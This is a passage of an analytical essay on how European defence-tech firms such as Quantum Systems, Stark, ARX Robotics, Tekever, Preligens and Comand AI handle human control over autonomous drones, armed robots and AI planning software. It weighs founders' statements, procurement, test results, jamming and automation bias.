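Quantum has since moved towards making weapons. Interceptors were an easy first step because they destroy other drones. Robotics Press' *Germany-Backed 15,000-Unit STRILA Contract Marks Quantum Systems’ Shift*, a thin source, describes a German-funded order for 15,000 interceptors built with the Ukrainian manufacturer WIY Drones. On 8 October 2026, hartpunkt's *Skyron-600* reported that Quantum plans an interceptor that flies at over 600 km/h, to better counter Russia's jet-powered attack drones. At that speed it covers a kilometre in six seconds, so software would have to do much of the steering, which few people would object to because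 the target has no one on board.

Strike weapons became a possibility for Quantum in July 2026, when it raised $1.2 billion. Großwald's *Quantum Systems Raises USD 1.2 Billion at an USD 8 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Seibel told the Financial Times that investors who were uncomfortable with lethal systems "had a chance here to exit". He named deep-strike missiles as an option. The Next Web's *Quantum Systems raises $1.2bn and doubles its valuation to $8bn* (2026) reports that he also left open a merger with Stark, although a Stark spokesperson said there were no such plans.

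By 20 October Quantum was examining a move into strike weapons and space, according to hartpunkt's *Quantum Systems prüft Engagement in den Bereichen Strike und Space* (2026). The company had just demonstrated a drone that it said reached about 777 km/h. It couldn't make the second flight needed for an official record because it lost contact with the drone, even though no enemy was jamming the link.

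### A different voice from Quantum Systems UK

Vito Tomasi, managing director of Quantum Systems UK but not a founder, has come close to contradicting Seibel. In *Autonomy is not intelligence*, an undated article in Business Reporter that Quantum paid for, he calls the idea that fully autonomous drones are the future of defence "a dangerous misconception". He argues that AI should filter information and prepare decisions, while final responsibility stays "in human hands".

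Tomasi and Seibel both start from the fact that in Ukraine GPS disappears, radio links break and data is out of date. Seibel concludes that the machine must be able to carry on alone, while Tomasi concludes that a machine alone is most likely to fail in those conditions, because people are better at handling the unexpected. Both conclusions are plausible, and if both are right, a drone may be cut off from human judgement when it most needs it.

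Tomasi does not explain what an armed drone should do then. He also writes that humans provide judgement "when needed, especially in complex or ambiguous situations", which does not commit him to human judgement in every situation. Someone still has to decide which situations are simple, and if the drone does that, it makes the most important decision itself.

### What the operator does with Virtus

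Stark's flagship is Virtus, a loitering munition that has a range of over 130 kilometres and can fly for up to 90 minutes. The company's clearest statement about human approval came from Philip Lockwood, a managing director whom no account lists as a founder. According to OODA Loop's *Fully autonomous strike drones within technological reach, says German start-up*, he said in April 2025 that drones able to pick and hit targets without human approval were "not far off". This was a forecast about technology, and he may not have meant it as a plan.

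When Uwe Horstmann became chief executive in October 2025, he praised Stark's speed, talent and "dedication to protect Europe". When Stark signed its contract with the Bundeswehr, he spoke of deterrence and trust in innovative companies (Stark 2026). He did not say in either statement who approves an attack, so Seibel's remarks from 2024 are still the best guide to what a founder wanted Stark to build, although Seibel has since withdrawn from running the company. Johannes Schaback, the chief technology officer, is better placed than Horstmann or Seibel to explain what Virtus does when its link fails.

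The Bundeswehr's own description is more reassuring. Its press office writes, in a text CPM Defence Network published as *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), that such munitions can wait over an area, find targets and attack them after the operator has decided, which keeps a human in the loop. Software does most of what comes before and after that decision. According to DroneXL's *Stark unveils fully autonomous strike drones* (2025), it flies the drone without a pilot, helps it evade defences and tracks moving targets.

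Stark's command software, Minerva, runs both Virtus and the company's unmanned boat, as Lunden reported in *Uwe Horstmann Takes the Reins as Stark CEO* (2025). Stark's job advertisement *Head of Mission Delivery and Operations* (2026) describes a single software platform that combines navigation, targeting and mission control with the operator's screen. This is convenient, but the system that proposes a target also controls how the operator sees it. If it labels a bus as a troop carrier, the operator needs to see the video as well as the label to catch the mistake.

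Stark's Virtus takes off and lands vertically, and the company advertises that soldiers can reuse it in training. If it can also return safely from a real mission, an operator who has doubts about an attack can call the drone back without wasting an expensive munition.

Stark has also tested Virtus and Minerva in a Bundeswehr swarm exercise, together with Quantum's Vector reconnaissance drone. Seibel's two companies, which investors had insisted on separating, thus supplied the systems for both finding a target and attacking it. According to an undated Stark press release, the aim was to shorten the time between those two steps, with a usable capability by 2027. This would weaken human control if operators had less time to look at the video, but not if the time were saved by sending coordinates automatically instead of reading them out over the radio.

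### The Bundeswehr's order and the tests

The Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 on 25 February 2026. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the terms:

| | HX-2 | Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| Initial order | about €270 million | about €270 million |
| Number of munitions | 4,300 | 2,200 |
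| Average per munition | about €63,000 | about €123,000 |
| Cap without new approval | €1 billion | €1 billion |

The averages are simple division and may include equipment other than the drones. The whole framework could reach €4.4 billion by 2029, but the committee also required that series-produced munitions pass qualification before the Bundeswehr may buy them. In November 2026 the Bundeswehr's firm orders still covered only munitions for the tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

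In late 2025 Stark's Virtus drone missed both its targets in an exercise at a British base in Kenya, where one drone caught fire on impact, and it had failed twice in Germany a few days earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post. In December General Breuer rejected such criticism and put the probability of a hit at over 90 percent for both munitions, as Kohanets and Frolova write in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. If Virtus had a 90 percent chance of hitting under the conditions of the earlier trials, it would miss four times in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so either Stark had fixed something or Breuer's tests were easier.

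According to Großwald, Virtus then passed its trials with live warheads at the end of August 2026, and the HX-2 passed its own in mid-November. The Bundeswehr's text mentions only the November week. The drones had to hit assigned targets reliably, and the warheads had to work. A German brigade in Lithuania is to get the munitions from 2027.

These tests were sensible, but they covered only the last part of an attack. Hitting an assigned tank on an empty range does not show that a drone can pick out the right vehicle on a busy road, or that its operator would notice if it picked the wrong one. The contracts also contain innovation clauses so that the munitions can keep up with fast-moving technology. A software update could change how a drone recognises targets after it has passed the tests, so the army would have to repeat some of them.

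### Jamming and terminal guidance

Drone makers update their software so often mainly because of jamming. Seibel told Lewin that Quantum did well in its first year in Ukraine, but that in the second "nothing worked" because Russia blocked GPS and radio. Quantum survived by developing software on the spot, and Seibel concluded that "if you're not in Ukraine, you do not exist as a manufacturer."

Jamming is also the best argument for terminal guidance. A jammer near a target is strongest where the pilot most needs a clear picture. At 120 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 15 seconds. It needs autonomy only for those 15 seconds, and a person has still chosen the target.

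Seibel goes further, arguing that if the enemy jams the whole area, nobody sees the target, so either the machine chooses it or there is no attack. But in 2024 Quantum's own reconnaissance drones found targets without GPS or a pilot, flew to a place without jamming and sent their findings back for a human to judge.

An attack drone could do the same if it had time. If it had to fly five kilometres to regain its link and five kilometres back, the trip would take five minutes at 120 km/h. A parked gun would still be there, but a truck moving at 36 km/h would have travelled three kilometres. Both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, though only over distances much shorter than Virtus's range. Jamming is therefore a real reason for autonomous selection of moving targets far behind the front, but a weak one for most other targets.

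### Auterion: open code and swarms

Lorenz Meier came to the same problem from civilian robotics. In 2011 he started PX4, an open-source autopilot, the software that keeps a drone stable and flies it along a route. Its licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code without asking him, whether for surveying crops or dropping bombs. Auterion, the company he later co-founded, builds commercial products on PX4 and now sells to armed forces.

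Open code helps human control because an army can inspect the autopilot instead of trusting the manufacturer. Inspection matters most for image recognition, but it helps least there, because recognition depends on a trained neural network and reading the code reveals little about which vehicles the network will confuse.

Open code also restricts what a founder can promise. Meier cannot withdraw PX4 from an enemy or from a manufacturer whose weapons he dislikes, so he can set conditions on human approval only for the products Auterion sells on top of it. Helsing, by comparison, can choose its customers and, within limits, what its drones will do.

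In December 2025 Auterion tested a swarm of eight short-range and two fixed-wing drones in Munich. In a later live-fire test in the United States, one operator sent three drones against three targets. In a swarm, software assigns tasks, such as where each drone flies and which target it attacks. The operator may have picked every target or only started the mission, and the number of drones does not show which. The American test was an easy case for human control because an operator can easily look at each of three targets before the attack.

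Larger swarms are harder to supervise. If 20 targets come up for approval within one minute, a single operator has three seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find the vehicle on the screen, let alone notice a child beside it. These figures are illustrative and don't measure any Auterion system.

The operator could approve the targets earlier and take longer over them. At 30 seconds each, approving 20 targets takes ten minutes. In that time, the first vehicle on the list could travel six kilometres at 36 km/h, and the drone would have to find it again without the operator's help.

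## ARX Robotics, Tekever, Preligens and Comand AI: the user's responsibility and human judgement

ARX Robotics, Tekever, Preligens and Comand AI mostly sell products that don't carry out attacks, so their founders can leave lethal decisions to the customer more easily than a maker of strike drones can.

ARX's argument is that it supplies a platform and the army decides how to use it. This has four premises:

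1. The product has many uses, and most of them hurt nobody.
2. Someone other than the maker adds the weapon.
3. The maker has little influence over the product after delivery.
4. The army will use it responsibly.

A different argument suits Preligens and Comand AI, namely that the software analyses and the officer decides. It has three premises:

1. Analysing a situation is separate from deciding what to do about it.
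2. The officer knows enough to notice when the analysis is wrong.
3. The officer has time to check it and is free to reject it.

Both arguments work for some products, such as road maps, whose publishers nobody blames for an invasion. They are less convincing for a robot with a gun mount or software that writes the plan of attack.

### ARX Robotics and the gun on the robot

ARX builds the Gereon, a family of unmanned ground vehicles. Marc Wietfeld, a co-founder and former German army officer, told Sraders in October 2024 that ARX would not arm its robots itself, but its customers might (*ARX Robotics in talks to raise Series A*, 2024). An army can equip a Mercedes G-wagon for battle, he said, and "they can do it also with one of our robots". He had no moral qualms about this because he trusted governments to do the right thing. Sraders does not quote his co-founders, the former officer Stefan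 Röbel and the finance lead Maximilian Wied, so it is unclear whether they share his view.

The comparison with the G-wagon was fair at the time. ARX's robots carried supplies, rescued soldiers and imitated enemy gunfire in training, and the company also had airport projects for moving baggage and patrolling runways.

Less than a year later, in September 2025, ARX unveiled the Combat Gereon at the DSEI arms fair in London. According to GovCon Exec's *ARX Robotics Unveils Unmanned Ground Vehicle for Combat*, it carried LOKI, a remote weapon station from the Slovenian company Valhalla Turrets. This is a gun mount that a person aims and fires from a distance, using a camera. ARX had not made the gun, so Wietfeld could still say that he had kept his word, but the company had gone from leaving the option of a weapon open to advertising it.

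In October 2026 ARX and the Ukrainian company ROBONEERS completed the first tests of a Gereon with ROBONEERS' combat module, SABER, according to CPM Defence Network's *ARX Robotics und ROBONEERS ermöglichen Interoperabilität von SABER und GEREON* (2026). The two companies plan a fire-support system for Ukraine. EconoTimes' *ARX Robotics and ROBONEERS Complete Initial GEREON-SABER Integration Tests* (2026) reports that ARX aims to integrate the first modules by the end of the year, in one version for the M2, a heavy machine gun, and another for the MK 19, an automatic grenade launcher. UZA's *Germaniya va Ukraina jangovar robotni sinovdan o‘tkazdi* (2026) gives the end of 2026 for the first delivery to soldiers, but EconoTimes reports that ARX gave no delivery date.

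Wietfeld's 2024 statement is therefore out of date. Another company still makes the weapon, but ARX now helps to fit it, so the second premise of the platform argument no longer holds.

Euronews' *Germany and Ukraine test armed ground robot for frontline deployment* (2026) describes the armed robot as remote-controlled, so a person fires it and it is not an autonomous weapon. GovCon Exec mentions "autonomous functions" on the Combat Gereon without listing them. The synopsis of NATO's *Inside ARX Robotics* (2026), a video filmed in May, is a little more specific, stating that ARX's products help armies automate logistics, reconnaissance and the evacuation of casualties. The footage shows an operator steering a Gereon with a handheld controller.

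There is a decent case for a gun of this kind. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching may shoot early out of fear, whereas an operator a few kilometres away risks only a robot and can wait. Losing the radio link is also less of a problem for a ground robot, which can stop and hold its fire, than for a loitering munition, which must keep flying or come down. The worst likely result is that the enemy captures the robot. On the other hand, the operator sees the car through a camera, and may find it easier to shoot at people from a safe distance.

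### Finding targets for other weapons

An unarmed Gereon can also be part of an attack. In November 2026 ARX's British subsidiary took two of them to Kenya for Exercise Haraka Storm and connected them to ASGARD, the British Army's AI-enabled targeting network. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports the company's claim that the system identified targets and sent them to the network, which made the army's process of sensing, deciding and acting ten times faster. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) adds that the robots served as forward spotters and linked with HX-2 drones. The HX-2 is Helsing's munition, so ARX's robots can find targets for it.

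The tenfold figure is hard to judge without the actual times. A cut from five hours to 30 minutes would still leave a person plenty of time to look at the target, but a cut from five minutes to 30 seconds would leave very little.

David Roberts, who runs ARX's British subsidiary and is not a founder, told West that the aim was to give soldiers better information sooner and to reduce the risks they face. Using robots as scouts does both. During an exercise in Estonia, the company said its robot could operate up to 20 kilometres ahead of the troops, where a human scout would be in great danger. But in a modern army, reconnaissance can lead to a strike within minutes, even though it is one of the uses that make the platform look harmless.

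### What ARX does after delivery

The weakest premise is that the maker has little influence after delivery, and the best evidence against it comes from Wietfeld. He told NATO in a video that ARX has several hundred robots in daily use at the front in Ukraine. The first one it donated "failed immediately", and ARX came back three months later with a new design for the battlefield. From this he concluded that new technologies are "nothing you can just hand over", and that companies are now "very involved in the usage". ARX has a Ukrainian subsidiary that supports the soldiers every day. One of its field engineers, who gives his name as Sylvain, said in the same video that the Ukrainians report back after every mission and that ARX improves the robots accordingly.

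This is good engineering, and probably the only way to build something that works in Ukraine, but it is very different from selling someone a G-wagon. If the camera on an armed Gereon made civilians hard to recognise, ARX would be among the first to know and could fix it in the next version. The commander is still responsible for each attack, but a company that knows this much shares responsibility for faults it could have corrected.

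Whether governments deserve Wietfeld's trust depends on the government. He named European defence ministries and Ukraine as ARX's customers, and they are easier to trust than most. Florian Seibel also left the decision to politicians but complained that they had not yet written clear rules, while Wietfeld's trust doesn't seem to depend on such rules.

In the NATO interview, he did not discuss weapons or human approval, or say which decisions he would leave to a person. His closest comment was that Europe must use AI "to decide faster and to act better than our enemies", because its enemies may outnumber it.

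### Tekever: drones for good or bad

Ricardo Mendes makes a broader version of the platform argument. In *Taking the Lead*, a speech at the United Nations' Counter-Terrorism Week in 2023, he compared drones to cars, computers and the internet, which people can use "for good or bad". He said regulation would not be able to fully contain the bad uses, and that to counter terrorism "our only option is to go faster".

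This argument is reasonable for terrorists, who don't obey regulations and can buy drones in a shop. It is much weaker for armies, because governments obey at least some of the rules they sign and can buy large drones only from a limited number of makers who need export licences. Rules about guns and poisons can't prevent every misuse either, but few people see that as a reason to abolish those rules.

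Tekever is also more involved than a carmaker in how customers use its products. In the same speech, Mendes advertised an "as-a-service" model in which customers concentrate on the mission and leave everything else to Tekever, "including operation". His examples were mostly civilian or police work, such as watching for smugglers in the English Channel and protecting oil pipelines in Africa. But if an army bought the service in a war, and Tekever's staff flew the drone that found a target, the company could hardly say it had only supplied a platform.

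One of Mendes's examples was the AR3, which Tekever flew from ships to prevent piracy off Nigeria. In May 2025 the Royal Air Force introduced StormShroud, an AR3 that carries a radar jammer made by Leonardo. The jammer doesn't kill anyone itself, but it is meant to blind enemy air defences so that fighter jets can get through. With another company's payload, the same drone has gone from looking for pirates to supporting air attacks. This is an example of the platform argument, and it shows that calling a drone a "surveillance" drone is a poor guide to its later uses.

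Mendes told Gomes in 2025 that Tekever's work in Ukraine rested on an awareness of being "on the right side of history", with technology that saves lives. By then its drones had flown 10,000 hours of reconnaissance there. Helping Ukraine defend itself is a strong justification for those flights, but it depends on the customer and would not carry over to the next one. Mendes has not said in either place how much a drone should decide by itself. Gomes quotes no other founder, and Mendes calls himself only "the most visible face" of the management, so we can't infer Pedro Sinogas's views from what Mendes says.

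### Preligens: what the analyst never sees

Preligens made its name with software that finds military objects in satellite images. Software of this kind generally works like this:

1. People mark aircraft, ships and vehicles in a large number of images.
2. A neural network learns from these examples what each type looks like from above.
3. In a new image, the network draws a box around everything it recognises and gives each box a label and a confidence score.
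4. The software counts the objects and compares the result with earlier images of the same place.
5. If something has changed, such as 25 bombers at a base that usually has ten, it alerts an analyst.

The network has few pixels to work with. If one pixel covers half a metre, a truck eight metres long takes up 16 by 5 pixels, and a person about one. The software may detect the truck but can't identify who is in it.

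An analyst can look at the image behind a false alarm and dismiss it, but nobody corrects a missed object in the same way, because the software is meant to spare people from looking at every image. When it gives no alert, the software has in practice decided that there is nothing to see. This division of work is reasonable, since no army has enough analysts, but it makes analysis and decision less separate than the argument requires.

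Arnaud Guérin published his views on ethics in La Tribune in June 2021, when he was president of the company. Guérin (2021), in *AI ethics*, wrote that algorithms assist people in collecting, sorting and analysing information, and proposed four kinds of safeguard:

- Employees should understand what they are building and what it can do in the real world.
- Developers should design each algorithm for a precise purpose.
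- Companies should follow the law on sales and, if necessary, exclude further customers on the basis of their own research.
- Developers should teach users enough to make informed use of the software, and explain how it reaches its results.

He thought that designing an algorithm for a precise purpose would guarantee that it could not serve a "potentially deviant cause". This is too optimistic, because an algorithm that counts aircraft on a runway is equally useful for checking compliance with an arms-control treaty and for planning to bomb the runway.

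Guérin's other proposals are better, and they require more of a maker than Wietfeld does. He wanted companies to turn away some customers they could legally sell to, instead of simply trusting governments. He also saw that an officer can't be the safeguard without understanding the software, and he made it the developer's job to provide that understanding. He wrote the article alone, so it isn't evidence of his co-founder Renaud Allioux's opinions.

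The article is now mainly of historical interest, because Safran bought Preligens in 2024 for about €220 million and renamed it Safran.AI. Safran now decides which customers to serve, and it has no obligation to keep the founders' promises. As an independent company, Preligens could say that it only analysed images, but Safran sells both software that can find a target and a guided bomb, the AASM, that can destroy it.

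### Comand AI: from orders to a plan

Comand AI's software, Prevail, deals with what happens after an army has found the enemy. Paul Billings, the company's vice president in Britain, demonstrated it to Hill (2025), in *Comand AI embed in the UK defence ahead of DSEI 2025*. Together with the description that Loïc Mougeolle gave Sifted, which BeBeez republished, the process is roughly this:

1. Prevail takes in the orders from higher command and helps the staff work out what their unit has to achieve.
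2. It evaluates the terrain, using open map data and recent satellite images.
3. It assesses the threats.
4. It generates possible courses of action, with a timeline of what each unit does.
5. The officers play these through and compare them by criteria such as logistics or flexibility.
6. The officers use the software to send orders to human and robot units.

A second component, Lessons, extracts advice from reports, doctrine and interviews and feeds it automatically into the planning. In the French army it cut this work from up to four months to two weeks. Hill saw it process interviews with Vietnam War veterans, while the demonstration's plan was for the forests south of Chornobyl. Some lessons about forests will apply in both places, but someone has to identify those that don't.

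Officers choose the plan and Prevail fires no weapons, but step 4 limits the plans they can choose from. Suppose the software places an enemy headquarters in a village and proposes three plans, all of which begin with artillery fire on it. A commander could spend an hour comparing the plans for the advance and barely consider whether to shell the village. Commanders relied on their staff's proposals long before AI, but they can ask a staff officer how sure he is that the headquarters is there, and he can go and find out.

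Mougeolle's views on the commander's role must be inferred from his remarks to journalists. Around the end of 2024, when Comand AI raised a funding round, he told Sifted that the company wanted to "augment" officers to plan and run operations "four times faster and with four times less people". In a statement on the round, quoted in Rocking Robots' *Comand AI secures €8.5 million in funding for military AI*, he said that the platform "equips officers with advanced tactical capabilities". Both remarks present the platform as a tool that makes officers more capable and leaves them in charge.

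He sounded different by June 2026, when the company raised another €32 million and he predicted operations in which "perception, decision and action are defined and executed by algorithms" (Lunden, 2026, *Comand AI raises €32M for its C2 software*). Comand AI says that a human still makes every final decision, according to *While Helsing and Anduril chase billion-dollar valuations, Comand AI raised €32M* (The Next Web, 2026).

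The neater formula "AI handles analysis, not authority" comes from Comand AI's partner Airbus, not from Mougeolle. Airbus' *Turning Data into Decisions, Faster* adds that the final responsibility for decisions must stay in human hands. This is compatible with Mougeolle's prediction if he meant that software works out the details once a commander has chosen the plan. But he included "decision" in his list, and making the final call on a decision that an algorithm has already defined is closer to formally approving it than to making it. He may also just have been selling the company to investors.

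### How much attention is left

Planning four times faster with a quarter of the people reduces the human work by a factor of 16. For example, a plan that took 12 officers four hours, or 48 hours of work, would take three officers one hour, or three hours of work. Billings claimed an even larger reduction for his demonstration, which he said did in three minutes what would take 12 to 15 people half an hour.

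Much of the lost work is no loss. Billings described staff drawing on plastic sheets over a map with felt-tip pens, and nobody exercises moral judgement by colouring in a river. But people notice mistakes while they do tedious work, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice them. If each officer has a 10 percent chance of spotting that the village is full of civilians, 12 officers have a 72 percent chance that at least one of them will, and three have 27 percent. (The 10 percent is invented, and real officers influence each other, but the direction is right.)

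The French army raised this problem itself in the programme for a study day (Armée de Terre, 2023). It asked how a commander under time pressure could still make a decision that was more than a default choice, and how to keep AI from turning officers into "simples opérateurs spécialisés" (mere specialised operators). The most serious objection to the analysis argument is that an officer may have full authority to reject the software's plans and still accept every one, because the enemy leaves too little time to check them and the software is usually right.

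Automation bias makes this worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

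The participants were members of the public, and officers might do better. But bad advice should be harder to catch in planning than in identifying aircraft, because a battle plan has no right answer that an officer could look up. The result supports Guérin's view that makers must educate their users. It also suggests that a short course could be worse than none if it gives officers just enough knowledge to trust the software.

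Leroy (2026) reports in *Adieu les PPT, bonjour l'IA* that DCI, a French military training company, already lets officers on its courses try planning tools from Comand AI, Safran.AI and others. The officers learn to use AI as an aid to decisions, and the makers receive their feedback.

The best reply to the objection is that speed can give officers more time to think. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three officers of an American airborne brigade describe how they used AI tools in a large exercise. Their staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most brigades manage, and they say the main benefit was "cognitive time" for the conceptual work that machines can't do. They were judging their own work, without a comparison group, but their account is plausible. It also fits Mougeolle's talk of augmenting officers, although he emphasises speed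 and smaller staffs.

Each army decides whether to spend the saved time on thinking. *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (Siebold, 2026) reports that Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, wants AI tools to speed up decisions in war. The two halves of Mougeolle's aim also work against each other. If 12 officers finish a plan in one hour instead of four, they have 36 officer-hours left to question it. That falls to nine if the army has also cut the staff to three, and to none if the commander uses the speed to attack three hours earlier.
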